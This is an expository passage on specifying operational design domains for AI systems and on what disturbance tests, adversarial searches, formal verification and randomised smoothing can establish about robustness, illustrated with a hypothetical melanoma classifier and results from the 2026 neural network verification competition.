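A numerical limit is precise only if it comes with a method of measurement, which is why the rain limit specifies a five-minute average. If 2 mm of rain falls in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 2 mm per hour, well within the limit, but the five-minute average is 24 mm per hour, nearly five times the limit. The company should likewise define the classifier's focus score by a published formula or supply it as a tool, so that a clinic gets the same score for the same photograph.

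EU law already uses the operational design domain (ODD) in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer sets measurable limits for the ODD, and the driving system must recognise when the vehicle is leaving it and respond safely. When the European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, it defined automated valet parking as a driving feature for parking "within an operational design domain". A car that can only park itself in mapped garages can therefore qualify.

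On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Draft guidance on the rules covers operational design domains (ODDs) along with performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. Manufacturers must therefore argue that a particular system is safe, and that argument can't be specific without an ODD.

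### Separate conditions for the learned component

A car's operational design domain (ODD) describes the world around the vehicle, but a learned model receives only sensor data. Two cameras with different settings can produce photographs of different brightness in the same room. Aviation regulators have therefore begun to describe operating conditions both as the physical environment and as the data the model receives.

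Aircraft makers have long specified operating conditions for a whole product. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes the flight envelope, which sets out the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) in which an aircraft type must work properly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls such whole-product conditions the operational domain. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, adds a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component, meaning the trained model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

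The component's ODD refines the system's domain and can add parameters, such as camera brightness and contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges may be narrower than the system's. For example, an aircraft might fly in weather in which its vision model performs poorly, so the developer limits the model to better weather, and the aircraft must rely on other equipment the rest of the time. Occasionally a range is wider than the system needs, because training on extra data improves the model. Ranges can also depend on one another. The melanoma company might require 10 pixels per millimetre for most lesions but 20 for lesions less than 3 mm across.

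This separation makes the classifier's documents clearer. The whole product's operating conditions include blurred photographs, because its focus check has to reject them. The trained model's ODD is narrower and includes only photographs with a focus score of at least 70.

EASA gives only limited guidance on how to translate a description of operating conditions into a description of the input data, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). If the operating conditions are given as "specialist clinics", for example, it is hard to work out which pixel values those clinics will produce. EASA relies partly on experts, who should review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. This review includes conditions defined by meaning instead of measurement, such as the time of year.

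In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026 it released a draft of a new issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more techniques and to operations where the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). That year EASA also advised other aviation authorities to ask applicants where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for.

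EASA expects the test data to cover the component's whole ODD with the necessary "completeness and representativeness". Data are complete if they include all the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if those combinations occur in the right proportions. To check proportions, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, first set a target distribution for each parameter. They prefer to take it from real-world data, then simulation, then physical assumptions, and finally expert knowledge. They rejected the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, because even trivial differences become statistically significant in large data sets.

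One of their alternatives is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the target share of category x and Q(x) its share in the data, the divergence is

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The measure is zero if the shares match. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as strong evidence of representativeness, values from 0.05 to 0.15 as generally acceptable with a rationale, and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. These are their own guide values, because EASA sets none.

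Suppose 60% of the clinic's patients have light skin, 30% medium and 10% dark, while the shares in the test data are 80%, 16% and 4%. The divergence is about 0.11, which is in the acceptable range, even though the share of patients with dark skin in the test data is less than half that in the clinic. A single divergence score changes little when a small group is underrepresented, so the company should also publish the number of cases in each group.

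Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a combination of conditions occurs in one lesion out of 10,000, a representative sample of 1,000 lesions has about a 90% chance of not including it. The company would have to look for such cases deliberately, which would make the sample less representative. To address this, the company can keep two test sets or weight the results so that rare cases don't distort the overall figure.

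### Intended use in medicine

Medical-device regulation describes conditions mainly in terms of people and their roles. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the manufacturer specifies what the device is for, which patients and medical conditions it suits, and who should use it. The manufacturer also lists contraindications, which are circumstances in which nobody should use the device because it could do harm. Usability engineers add the setting, since a device that works in a quiet consulting room may be hard to operate in a moving ambulance.

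This approach covers matters such as the user's skill, which a carmaker's ODD can mostly leave out because a Level 4 car doesn't need a skilled driver. The classifier's output is only useful to someone who can weigh it against a full examination. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma not likely" may still remove the lesion because of the patient's history, while an untrained assistant may send the patient home.

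Intended use is a weak way to describe operating conditions because it relies on words that people apply differently. The company's declaration refers to patients "whom a family doctor has referred because of a suspicious lesion". In one region, cautious doctors may refer so many patients that only 5% of the lesions are melanomas, compared with 20% in the company's test. Both groups fit the declaration. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 69% to 32%. The company could add a numerical limit, for instance by restricting the declaration to clinics where between 10% and 30% of referred lesions turn out to be melanomas.

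A good declaration for the classifier therefore describes patients, users and their decisions as a medical manufacturer would, and photographs as an engineer would. Someone using only a carmaker's template would leave out the untrained assistant, while someone using only a medical template might accept "good-quality images" as a sufficient description of the photographs.

### Too many combinations

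Even with exact limits for each factor, there can be a very large number of combinations to test. Suppose the company lists eight factors: blur, lighting, skin tone, age, body site, lesion size, hair, and the pressure of the dermatoscope on the skin. If it uses four values for each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 melanomas, so doing this for every combination would take about nine million. Software can add blur to existing photographs, but it can't supply patients of every age with every skin tone.

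EASA mentions that the ODD could be divided into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and the data points in each box counted. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its inputs, with the number of intervals or values for each in parentheses, are the difference in altitude between the two aircraft (100), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 each), the time until they are closest (60) and the previous advice (9). Multiplying these numbers gives 55,296,000 boxes.

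Stefani and colleagues then reduced the number of boxes to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed. Removing combinations that they considered impossible or harmless left 76,416. They had 1.97 million rows of simulation data, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining boxes, or 2.6%. The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations had not been designed for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can still leave most boxes empty. The method also lists the empty boxes, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

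The reductions need as much scrutiny as the coverage figure, because each one depends on an argument. Some of these arguments are very strong. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can change altitude by at most 320 feet in six seconds. If a near-collision means a vertical gap of 100 feet or less, an aircraft 1,500 feet above or below another six seconds before their closest approach is safe whatever the system advises, provided the other aircraft flies level.

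Other reductions are more doubtful. Stefani and colleagues also removed cases in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, reasoning that the distance between them is growing. But a faulty system could advise a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, and testing only aircraft that are converging or flying level would not reveal this. The largest cut, from 55 million boxes to 192,000, depends on the intruder flying level, so the remaining boxes can't support a claim about intruders that climb or descend. A provider that makes such simplifications has to narrow the declared boundary to match, or test the omitted conditions separately.

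Covering every box would not prove the system safe either, because a box counts as covered if it contains a single data point, whether or not the system gave the right advice there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient. Their method also leaves out purely categorical parameters, such as camera model, which can't be put on a scale.

### Pairwise testing

Pairwise testing is a compromise that needs fewer cases than testing every combination. Testers choose cases so that every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor. EASA refers to this idea when it asks developers to evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".

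With three factors of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Camera | Skin | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Light | Cool |
| 2 | A | Dark | Warm |
| 3 | B | Light | Warm |
| 4 | B | Dark | Cool |

The four tests cover every pair of conditions, including camera B with dark skin, camera B with warm lighting, and dark skin with warm lighting, but no test combines all three. A classifier that fails only when camera B photographs dark skin in warm light therefore passes all four tests.

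For eight factors with four values each, a standard design needs only 32 tests instead of 65,536. But any three of those factors have 64 possible combinations of values, so 32 tests can include at most half of them. The usual defence of such a design is that most faults in ordinary software depend on one or two factors. This argument is weaker for a neural network, which computes its answer from all the pixels together and contains no separate rule for each camera or lighting condition.

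Pairwise testing also assumes that one test is enough to reveal a fault. A program that crashes on a certain pair of settings usually crashes every time, but a classifier with 90% sensitivity misses one melanoma in ten even in good conditions. One correct answer for camera B and dark skin is therefore very weak evidence. The company would need about 138 melanomas for each pair of values. In the standard design each pair occurs in two of the 32 tests, so the company would need 69 melanomas per test, or 2,208 in total. A study of that size is large but feasible, unlike one that requires nine million.

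The best plan is probably to combine pairwise coverage with a few larger combinations that experts suspect will cause errors. A dermatologist might point out that warm light reduces the contrast of brown lesions on dark skin, and that camera B exaggerates the effect. The company can then test that combination thoroughly. Neither method helps with a factor that nobody thought to list.

### Conditions that resist listing

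Rain, blur and altitude have units, but many of the conditions that matter for Annex III systems do not. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applications can list the language, file format, country and type of job, but it can't easily list writing styles. It could measure average sentence length, but two applicants with the same average may write quite differently, and the software may react to a difference the provider never measured.

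Writing style is easier to treat as a disturbance than as a range of conditions, because nobody can list every style. The provider can test whether style makes a difference by having people rewrite 500 applications in other styles, without changing the qualifications, and counting how many applicants drop off the shortlist. In the template, M is the share of qualified applicants on the shortlist, D is the set of rewritten versions, and δ might be two points. This works for warehouse jobs, but for a job in advertising, writing style is itself a qualification, so somebody has to decide which differences the software should ignore.

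A feedback loop can also arise here if applicants learn which phrases the software scores highly and begin to use them, whereas a car's performance in rain has no effect on the rain.

A change in labour law can change the right answer while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new law forbids employers from counting parental leave against an applicant. Applications still arrive in the same language and format, so every listed condition holds, but the software may now rank some of them unlawfully. No check on the inputs could reveal this. The provider can only state in the declaration which law the ranking reflects, for example Austrian labour law as of 1 March 2028, and review the software when that law changes.

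The ODD might carry over to such systems, since researchers have already adapted it to farm machinery and developed a similar "operational envelope" for ships. Driving is also harder to describe than ODD tables suggest. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that the range of traffic situations can be infinite and can change over time. A list of rain limits and road types doesn't capture everything that might happen on a street, but engineers still find it useful.

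But ships and tractors operate in a physical world with measurable conditions. If an ODD for job applications were restrictive about every attribute, every application would fall outside it, because each contains something the provider didn't specify, such as an unusual hobby. A fully permissive ODD would commit the provider to covering every kind of applicant. The workable solution is to choose between restrictive and permissive for each attribute, as OpenODD allows. The provider can be restrictive about language, country, type of job and the date of the law, since it can check each of these before the software ranks anyone. For style, career history and other features without a scale, it has to accept variety and support its claim with a representative sample and with tests like the rewritten applications.

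The result is weaker than a shuttle's ODD. An inspector can measure the rain and tell whether the shuttle should have been on the road, but may never be able to tell whether one applicant's writing style was inside the boundary. For Annex III systems, the provider should therefore state which limits an outsider can check for a single case and which hold only on average for a population. An employer who receives an application in an unfamiliar style would then know that the declared performance does not guarantee accuracy for that applicant.

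## What do robustness tests and proofs establish?

Once the maker of the melanoma classifier has set limits for blur and lighting, it needs evidence that the software works within them. It can degrade its test photographs by set amounts and measure how much performance drops, search for the most harmful change within a limit, or prove that no change within the limit alters the answer. Each method gives a stronger guarantee than the one before, but the changes it covers are less like those that occur in a clinic.

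### Measuring the loss under disturbances

Engineers learn more from a disturbance test, like the earlier one with blurred photographs, if they repeat it at several strengths, because they can then plot how performance falls as the disturbance gets stronger. They can also add noise to photographs, delete fields from application forms or paraphrase questions.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark whose design later tests followed. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, to the standard test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each corruption is applied at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network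 handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each network with AlexNet, an older one. If E(s, c) is a network's share of wrong answers for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

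where both sums run over the five severities. On undamaged photographs, the newer network ResNet-50 was wrong 23.9% of the time and AlexNet 43.5%, so the newer network made 45% fewer errors. Its average corruption error was 77%, a reduction of only 23%. Much of the progress on clean photographs had not carried over to damaged ones.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an objection that such benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications because they treat every corruption as new, even if the system has met it many times. A clinic's lamp, for example, tints every photograph the same way, so software that adjusted itself to recent images might do better than the benchmark suggests. The objection has little relevance to the melanoma classifier, because it doesn't change between releases.

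A provider setting a limit needs to know accuracy at each level of severity, because an average can hide a sudden drop. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested a plant disease classifier that was right on 99.57% of undamaged photographs. With added noise, accuracy was still 97.11% at the second of five severities, but it fell to 67.33% at the third and 20.16% at the fifth. Blur reduced accuracy by only 9 points on average, but accuracy at the highest severity was 64%. Other systems decline more steadily. One image classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) had accuracies of 61%, 53%, 39%, 25% and 18% as motion blur increased. A provider of the plant classifier could reasonably declare the second noise level as its limit, but the image classifier's results suggest no obvious limit.

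People are poor judges of which disturbances will harm a model's accuracy. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 133 disturbance settings. Across nine of the models, severe darkening reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass reduced it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing and geometric distortion. Most mild disturbances did almost no harm, so a small selection of tests can easily miss the damaging ones. One model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 13 of the 133 settings. A tester who picked ten settings at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 13.

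*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* reports that simple changes to skin photographs, such as rotating them or adjusting their brightness, produced inconsistent melanoma predictions for 16 of 101 lesions in one test set. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI*, hue had the greatest influence on a classifier's predicted probability of melanoma, followed by brightness, and sharpness had almost none. If the company's classifier behaves similarly, its limit on the colour of the lighting deserves more testing than its limit on blur. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) describe a suitable test method in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*. They added blur, colour and lighting defects to skin images, each controlled by a single number, and measured how accuracy changed as that number rose.

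A disturbance test estimates average performance under the disturbances that the testers applied, with the usual sampling error. Evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out. Simulated damage may also differ from real damage. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* added artificial hairs, measurement scales and light reflections to 500 images, and describes this as a controlled stress test, not a complete model of how real images vary. The main advantage of simulation is speed. Running 1,000 photographs through 75 settings takes 75,000 classifications, which one graphics processor can finish within minutes. Photographing real lesions under different lamps takes much longer, but it gives better evidence of how lamps affect performance.

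Tests with text show that a model's measured robustness can depend heavily on whether testers report the average or the worst result. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two language models' scores fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when researchers paraphrased the exam questions. *The Wording Effect* (2026) counted a problem as solved only if the model answered every rewording correctly. The language model Phi-4 had a reported score of 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, but only 38.2% under this stricter rule.

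The score falls as testers add rewordings, so the second result is less alarming than it looks. A model with an independent 94% chance of getting each of 15 versions right would get all 15 right only about 40% of the time. Still, a good average doesn't help an applicant whose wording the model gets wrong.

### Searching for the worst input

An adversarial test looks for the worst case directly. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for photograph x, y the correct answer and e the largest change the tester allows. Worst-case accuracy is the share of photographs for which

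f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most e.

A tester with access to the model's parameters can calculate whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the melanoma score. To hide a melanoma, the tester adjusts every pixel slightly to lower the score, keeps the total change within e, and repeats. This method, projected gradient descent, can get stuck, so testers restart it from many random points. For one set of images, researchers used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 evaluations per photograph.

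If the search succeeds, the altered photograph proves that the classifier is not robust there, and anyone can check it. A harmful change may still exist after a failed search, somewhere the tester didn't look. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from an annual comparison of programs that either find such inputs, known as counterexamples, or prove that none exist. One set of 60 problems contained counterexamples that its designers had hidden from gradient search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that relies on projected gradient descent, found none of them. The strongest program, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 45 of the problems.

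An adversarial test therefore gives only an upper bound on worst-case performance. Suppose the melanoma company's system correctly flags 180 of 200 melanomas, and the company finds a way to make it miss 60 of those 180. Worst-case sensitivity is then at most 120 out of 200, or 60%. A better search might lower this bound to 40%, but no search can raise it.

Researchers have often concluded that a defence was strong because their search for attacks was weak. Suppose the company's software rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the photograph. A slight change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The defence seems strong, but someone can calculate the directions on a copy of the model without the rounding step and use them to make changes large enough to survive rounding. In 2019,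 Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences, with some exceptions for small images.

Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made a network substantially more stable under ordinary disturbances in tests. A provider could have good reason to keep such a technique, as long as it doesn't present the improvement as protection against attack.

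The company should report how hard its testers searched, including the size limit, the number of steps and restarts, and whether they knew about the defence. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only submit inputs and observe outputs from those who can also inspect the model's parameters. A failed search by auditors who can't inspect the parameters is weaker evidence of robustness, because a real attacker may have them.

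### Proving that no harmful change exists

A proof replaces the search with a mathematical argument that covers every permitted input. A classifier is locally robust at photograph x and distance e if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e.

Researchers often measure the distance between an original image and an altered version by the largest change to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of one step lets each value rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are about 3^150,528 permitted versions, far too many to test one by one.

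Local robustness means that the answer stays the same around a given input, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a classifier can be stable around an image of a melanoma that it has labelled harmless. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) certifies regions in which a network's answer is consistently wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the answer is both correct and provably stable.

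Bound propagation, the most common method of proof, tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network receives the brightness x of one pixel. It calculates u = max(0, x − 0.5) and then the score s = x − u. It flags the lesion if s is above 0.35. The measured brightness is 0.5 and may vary by 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and u between 0 and 0.1. Subtracting the largest u from the smallest x gives a lower bound of 0.3 for s, which is below 0.35, so the proof attempt fails.

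But the bound is too pessimistic, because u reaches 0.1 only when x is 0.6, not when x is 0.4. Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 fixes this. Below that point, u is zero and s equals x, which is at least 0.4. Above it, x is at least 0.5 and u is at most 0.1, so s is at least 0.4. The score exceeds 0.35 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Exact solvers carry such splitting through to the end, so with enough time they find either a proof or a counterexample. But each unit like u whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce about a billion. Modern programs therefore calculate quick bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. They also keep track of how values such as x and u move together.

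The organisers presented the results of the 2026 competition in July. Its main track contained 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on five sets of problems.

| Network's task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
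| Classifying ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying small photographs (vision transformers) | up to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | up to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance problems once took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three programs have now solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. But a network's size doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The largest network was easier to verify than the small vision transformers, partly because some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. No program proved any of the traffic-sign problems. The overall 94% also depends on which problems the designers chose. They removed many easy cases from some sets, so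 the figure doesn't predict how often a provider's own proofs would succeed.

Proofs are easier for networks that developers train to be provable, but such training reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one that sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour images into ten categories. It correctly classified 83.5% of unaltered images, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95% on this task. When each pixel value could change by up to two steps, its certified accuracy was 66.0%. Another 6.6% of cases timed out, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, 1,433 of 10,000 cases were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, which would total almost 17 days if they were run one after another.

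Verification programs also contain bugs. The competition's organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one incorrect result or missing counterexample, and penalised another program, NeuralSAT, for 94. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be real progress, but a false proof could easily go unnoticed because the designers of these problems had removed most images with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Meanwhile, a provider could run two independent programs. One candidate is Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems without penalty and came second.

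Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. If a score is extremely close to the cut-off, the installed software might give a different answer from the idealised network in the proof. The company can guard against this by requiring a small margin above the cut-off.

Even a flawless proof of local robustness applies only to the photographs the company checked, so it doesn't cover the next patient's. If the company proves local robustness for 150 of its 200 test melanomas, it can estimate that about 75% of similar melanomas would also pass, but that estimate has a margin of error because it comes from a sample. Alternatively, the software could attempt a proof for each new photograph and tell the doctor when the proof fails, which is practical only if the proof takes seconds.

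### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internal calculations, so it suits networks that are too large for other proofs. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can change the original photograph without changing that answer.

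Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

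The software can't compute the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from the noisy copies. If 299 copies all get the same answer, the company can say with 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Higher confidence or a larger radius requires more copies, which the clinic's computer has to process for every patient.

The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The company would have to sell the smoothed version and measure its sensitivity again, since heavy noise can hide the fine structures that distinguish a melanoma. Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5, when no other certified defence had proved feasible on that dataset. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers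 have since obtained negative results about smoothing and extended it to regions of other shapes.

### From pixel distance to declared conditions

A radius of 1.16 doesn't correspond to any condition in the company's declaration. The proof covers changing one colour value in one pixel from zero to its maximum, which is a distance of 1. It doesn't cover brightening a photograph of 150,528 values by one step out of 255, a change nobody would notice, because that is a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. A light fog that raised every value by 50 steps would be a distance of 76, and a new camera may alter every pixel by more than 50 steps.

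Photographs of different patients differ even more. A proof that covers limited pixel changes to a photograph of one person's lesion on light skin does not cover a photograph of another person's lesion on dark skin. A provider that proved robustness for every melanoma on light skin would still have no proof for patients with other skin tones.

Researchers have tried to close part of this gap by proving robustness to semantic disturbances, which are meaningful real-world changes such as rotation. They describe the change by a formula with one or two unknowns instead of letting every pixel vary freely. For example, software can brighten a photograph evenly by adding the same number b to each pixel value. Engineers can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer, so that the verification program only has to consider the possible values of b. The 2026 competition reused some older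 problems about bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across an image. Such proofs cover only the changes that the formula describes. A warmer lamp also shifts colours, creates reflections and may trigger the camera's automatic correction, and b doesn't represent any of these effects.

Proofs also cover moving cameras, but only for very small movements. One set of problems in the competition concerned networks that recognise indoor objects while the camera shifts or turns. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples in six. The ranges included 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, far less than the tremor of a nurse's hand. In principle, engineers could cover a movement of one millimetre by joining 50 such proofs end to end. But a camera can shift along three axes and turn about three axes, and 50 steps for each would require about 16 billion proofs.

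If no formula describes a change, researchers can train a second network to imitate it. Another set of 72 problems used a network that had learned to slant handwritten digits. Several programs solved them all, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. The melanoma company could likewise train a network to imitate a new camera and prove that the classifier handles all of that network's output. It would then need photographs from the real camera to show that the imitation resembles it. If it had enough of those photographs, it could test the classifier on them instead.

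With language too, the inputs a proof covers may not match those the system receives. For one set of 1,080 problems, researchers generated rewordings of sentences, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around each group. Verification programs then had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. One program, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 662 cases, but some may be points that no real sentence produces. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

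### What ISO/IEC 24029 recommends

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, groups methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it lists performance metrics such as precision, recall and AUROC, and warns that a model may perform well on varied data from its own field but fail entirely on data from an unrelated one. They criticise it as highly generic because it surveys methods without specifying which a provider should choose for a particular product. A planned Part 3 should add tests and metrics.

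According to the page for CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Part 2 covers how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties". This methodology helps an engineer carry out a proof properly, but the provider still has to decide which property is worth proving. The melanoma company could follow every step for a change of one brightness level per pixel and learn nothing about how its system performs on images from the third camera.

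Formal proof is not yet clearly part of compliance work either. For technical robustness under Article 15, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* recommends red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses, but its list of methods doesn't include formal proofs.

### Are partial proofs worth having?

Defenders of formal methods can reply that a partial proof still rules out a whole class of failures. If the company proves that no change of up to two steps per pixel alters the label of a photograph, then no sensor noise or attack within that limit can alter it, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Disturbance tests and failed searches cannot establish this, however many the company runs. When a proof fails, the program may also produce a counterexample that engineers can study.

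This reply is strongest for networks with a few physically meaningful inputs. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation, so a proof can cover a whole range of situations instead of tiny changes to one recorded encounter. Another set of problems in the competition involved checking the safety of control systems with two to six inputs, across every state in the declared range. α,β-CROWN proved the safety property in six of the 12 problems and found violations in the other six. For such networks, the region a proof covers can match the declared boundary, provided that the sensors are accurate and the equations describe the machine correctly.

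The reply is weaker for photographs, because robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites work arguing that resistance to small pixel changes and resistance to rotations are separate properties. The melanoma company would probably learn more per euro by photographing the same lesions with different cameras and lamps than by running adversarial searches or proofs. Those become more valuable if someone has a reason to attack the software, such as the dermatologist who wants an insurer to pay for removing a harmless mole.

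If the company does publish a proof, it should claim no more than the result shows: "For 150 of 200 test melanomas, no change of up to one brightness step per pixel value alters the correct label." The certified sensitivity of 75% is lower than the declared minimum of 85%, but the two figures don't conflict, because the 85% is for ordinary photographs taken under the declared conditions, while the 75% holds even if an attacker chooses the worst permitted change to every photograph.

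## Why is it hard to test for conditions a system was not designed for?

A test requires a sample of cases from the conditions being tested and a correct answer for each. The maker of the melanoma classifier had both for adults and its two cameras, because it could photograph patients' lesions and a laboratory could determine which were melanomas. Outside the declared conditions, the company often has no sample, and sometimes there is no agreed correct answer either.

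Suppose the company's test left out conditions that make up a share u of a clinic's cases, and the software gets a share s of the remaining cases right. Its overall success rate is between (1 − u)s and (1 − u)s + u. If s is 90% and u is 2%, the overall rate is between 88.2% and 90.2%. The untested cases barely affect the overall rate, but the success rate for those patients could be anything from zero to 100%. The company usually doesn't know u either.

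Sometimes a test has no correct answer simply because the company never decided what the software should do. The declaration covers photographs of one lesion, but a nurse may send a photograph that shows two, one of them a melanoma. The software could flag the photograph, label each lesion or reject the file. Unless the company has chosen one of these responses, a tester can record what the software does but can't mark it right or wrong.

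### Excluded, foreseeable and unforeseen conditions

Untested conditions differ in how much the company could do about them.

| Type of condition | Example | Can the company get a sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the declaration | Patients under 18 | Yes, but melanomas are rare at that age and collecting images is expensive |
| Foreseeable but untested | The successor to camera B | Not until the manufacturer releases it |
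| Unforeseen | A new medicine that makes melanomas paler | No, because nobody has thought of it |

The last example is slightly misleading, since a condition that someone has written down is no longer unforeseen. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that the place of use can bring disturbances that are difficult to anticipate or quantify, but a new camera is not one of them. Nolte and colleagues connect the AI Act's robustness duty with research on distribution shifts, and use an upgraded X-ray machine as a standard example of such a shift.

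Carmakers have a related classification in ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on hazards that arise even when no part has broken. For example, a car's camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A grid of these categories for the classifier might look like this.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
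|---|---|---|
| Known | Camera A in ordinary clinic light | Tattoo ink across the lesion |
| Unknown | A firmware update that changes nothing important | A new skin cream that blurs the edges of melanomas |

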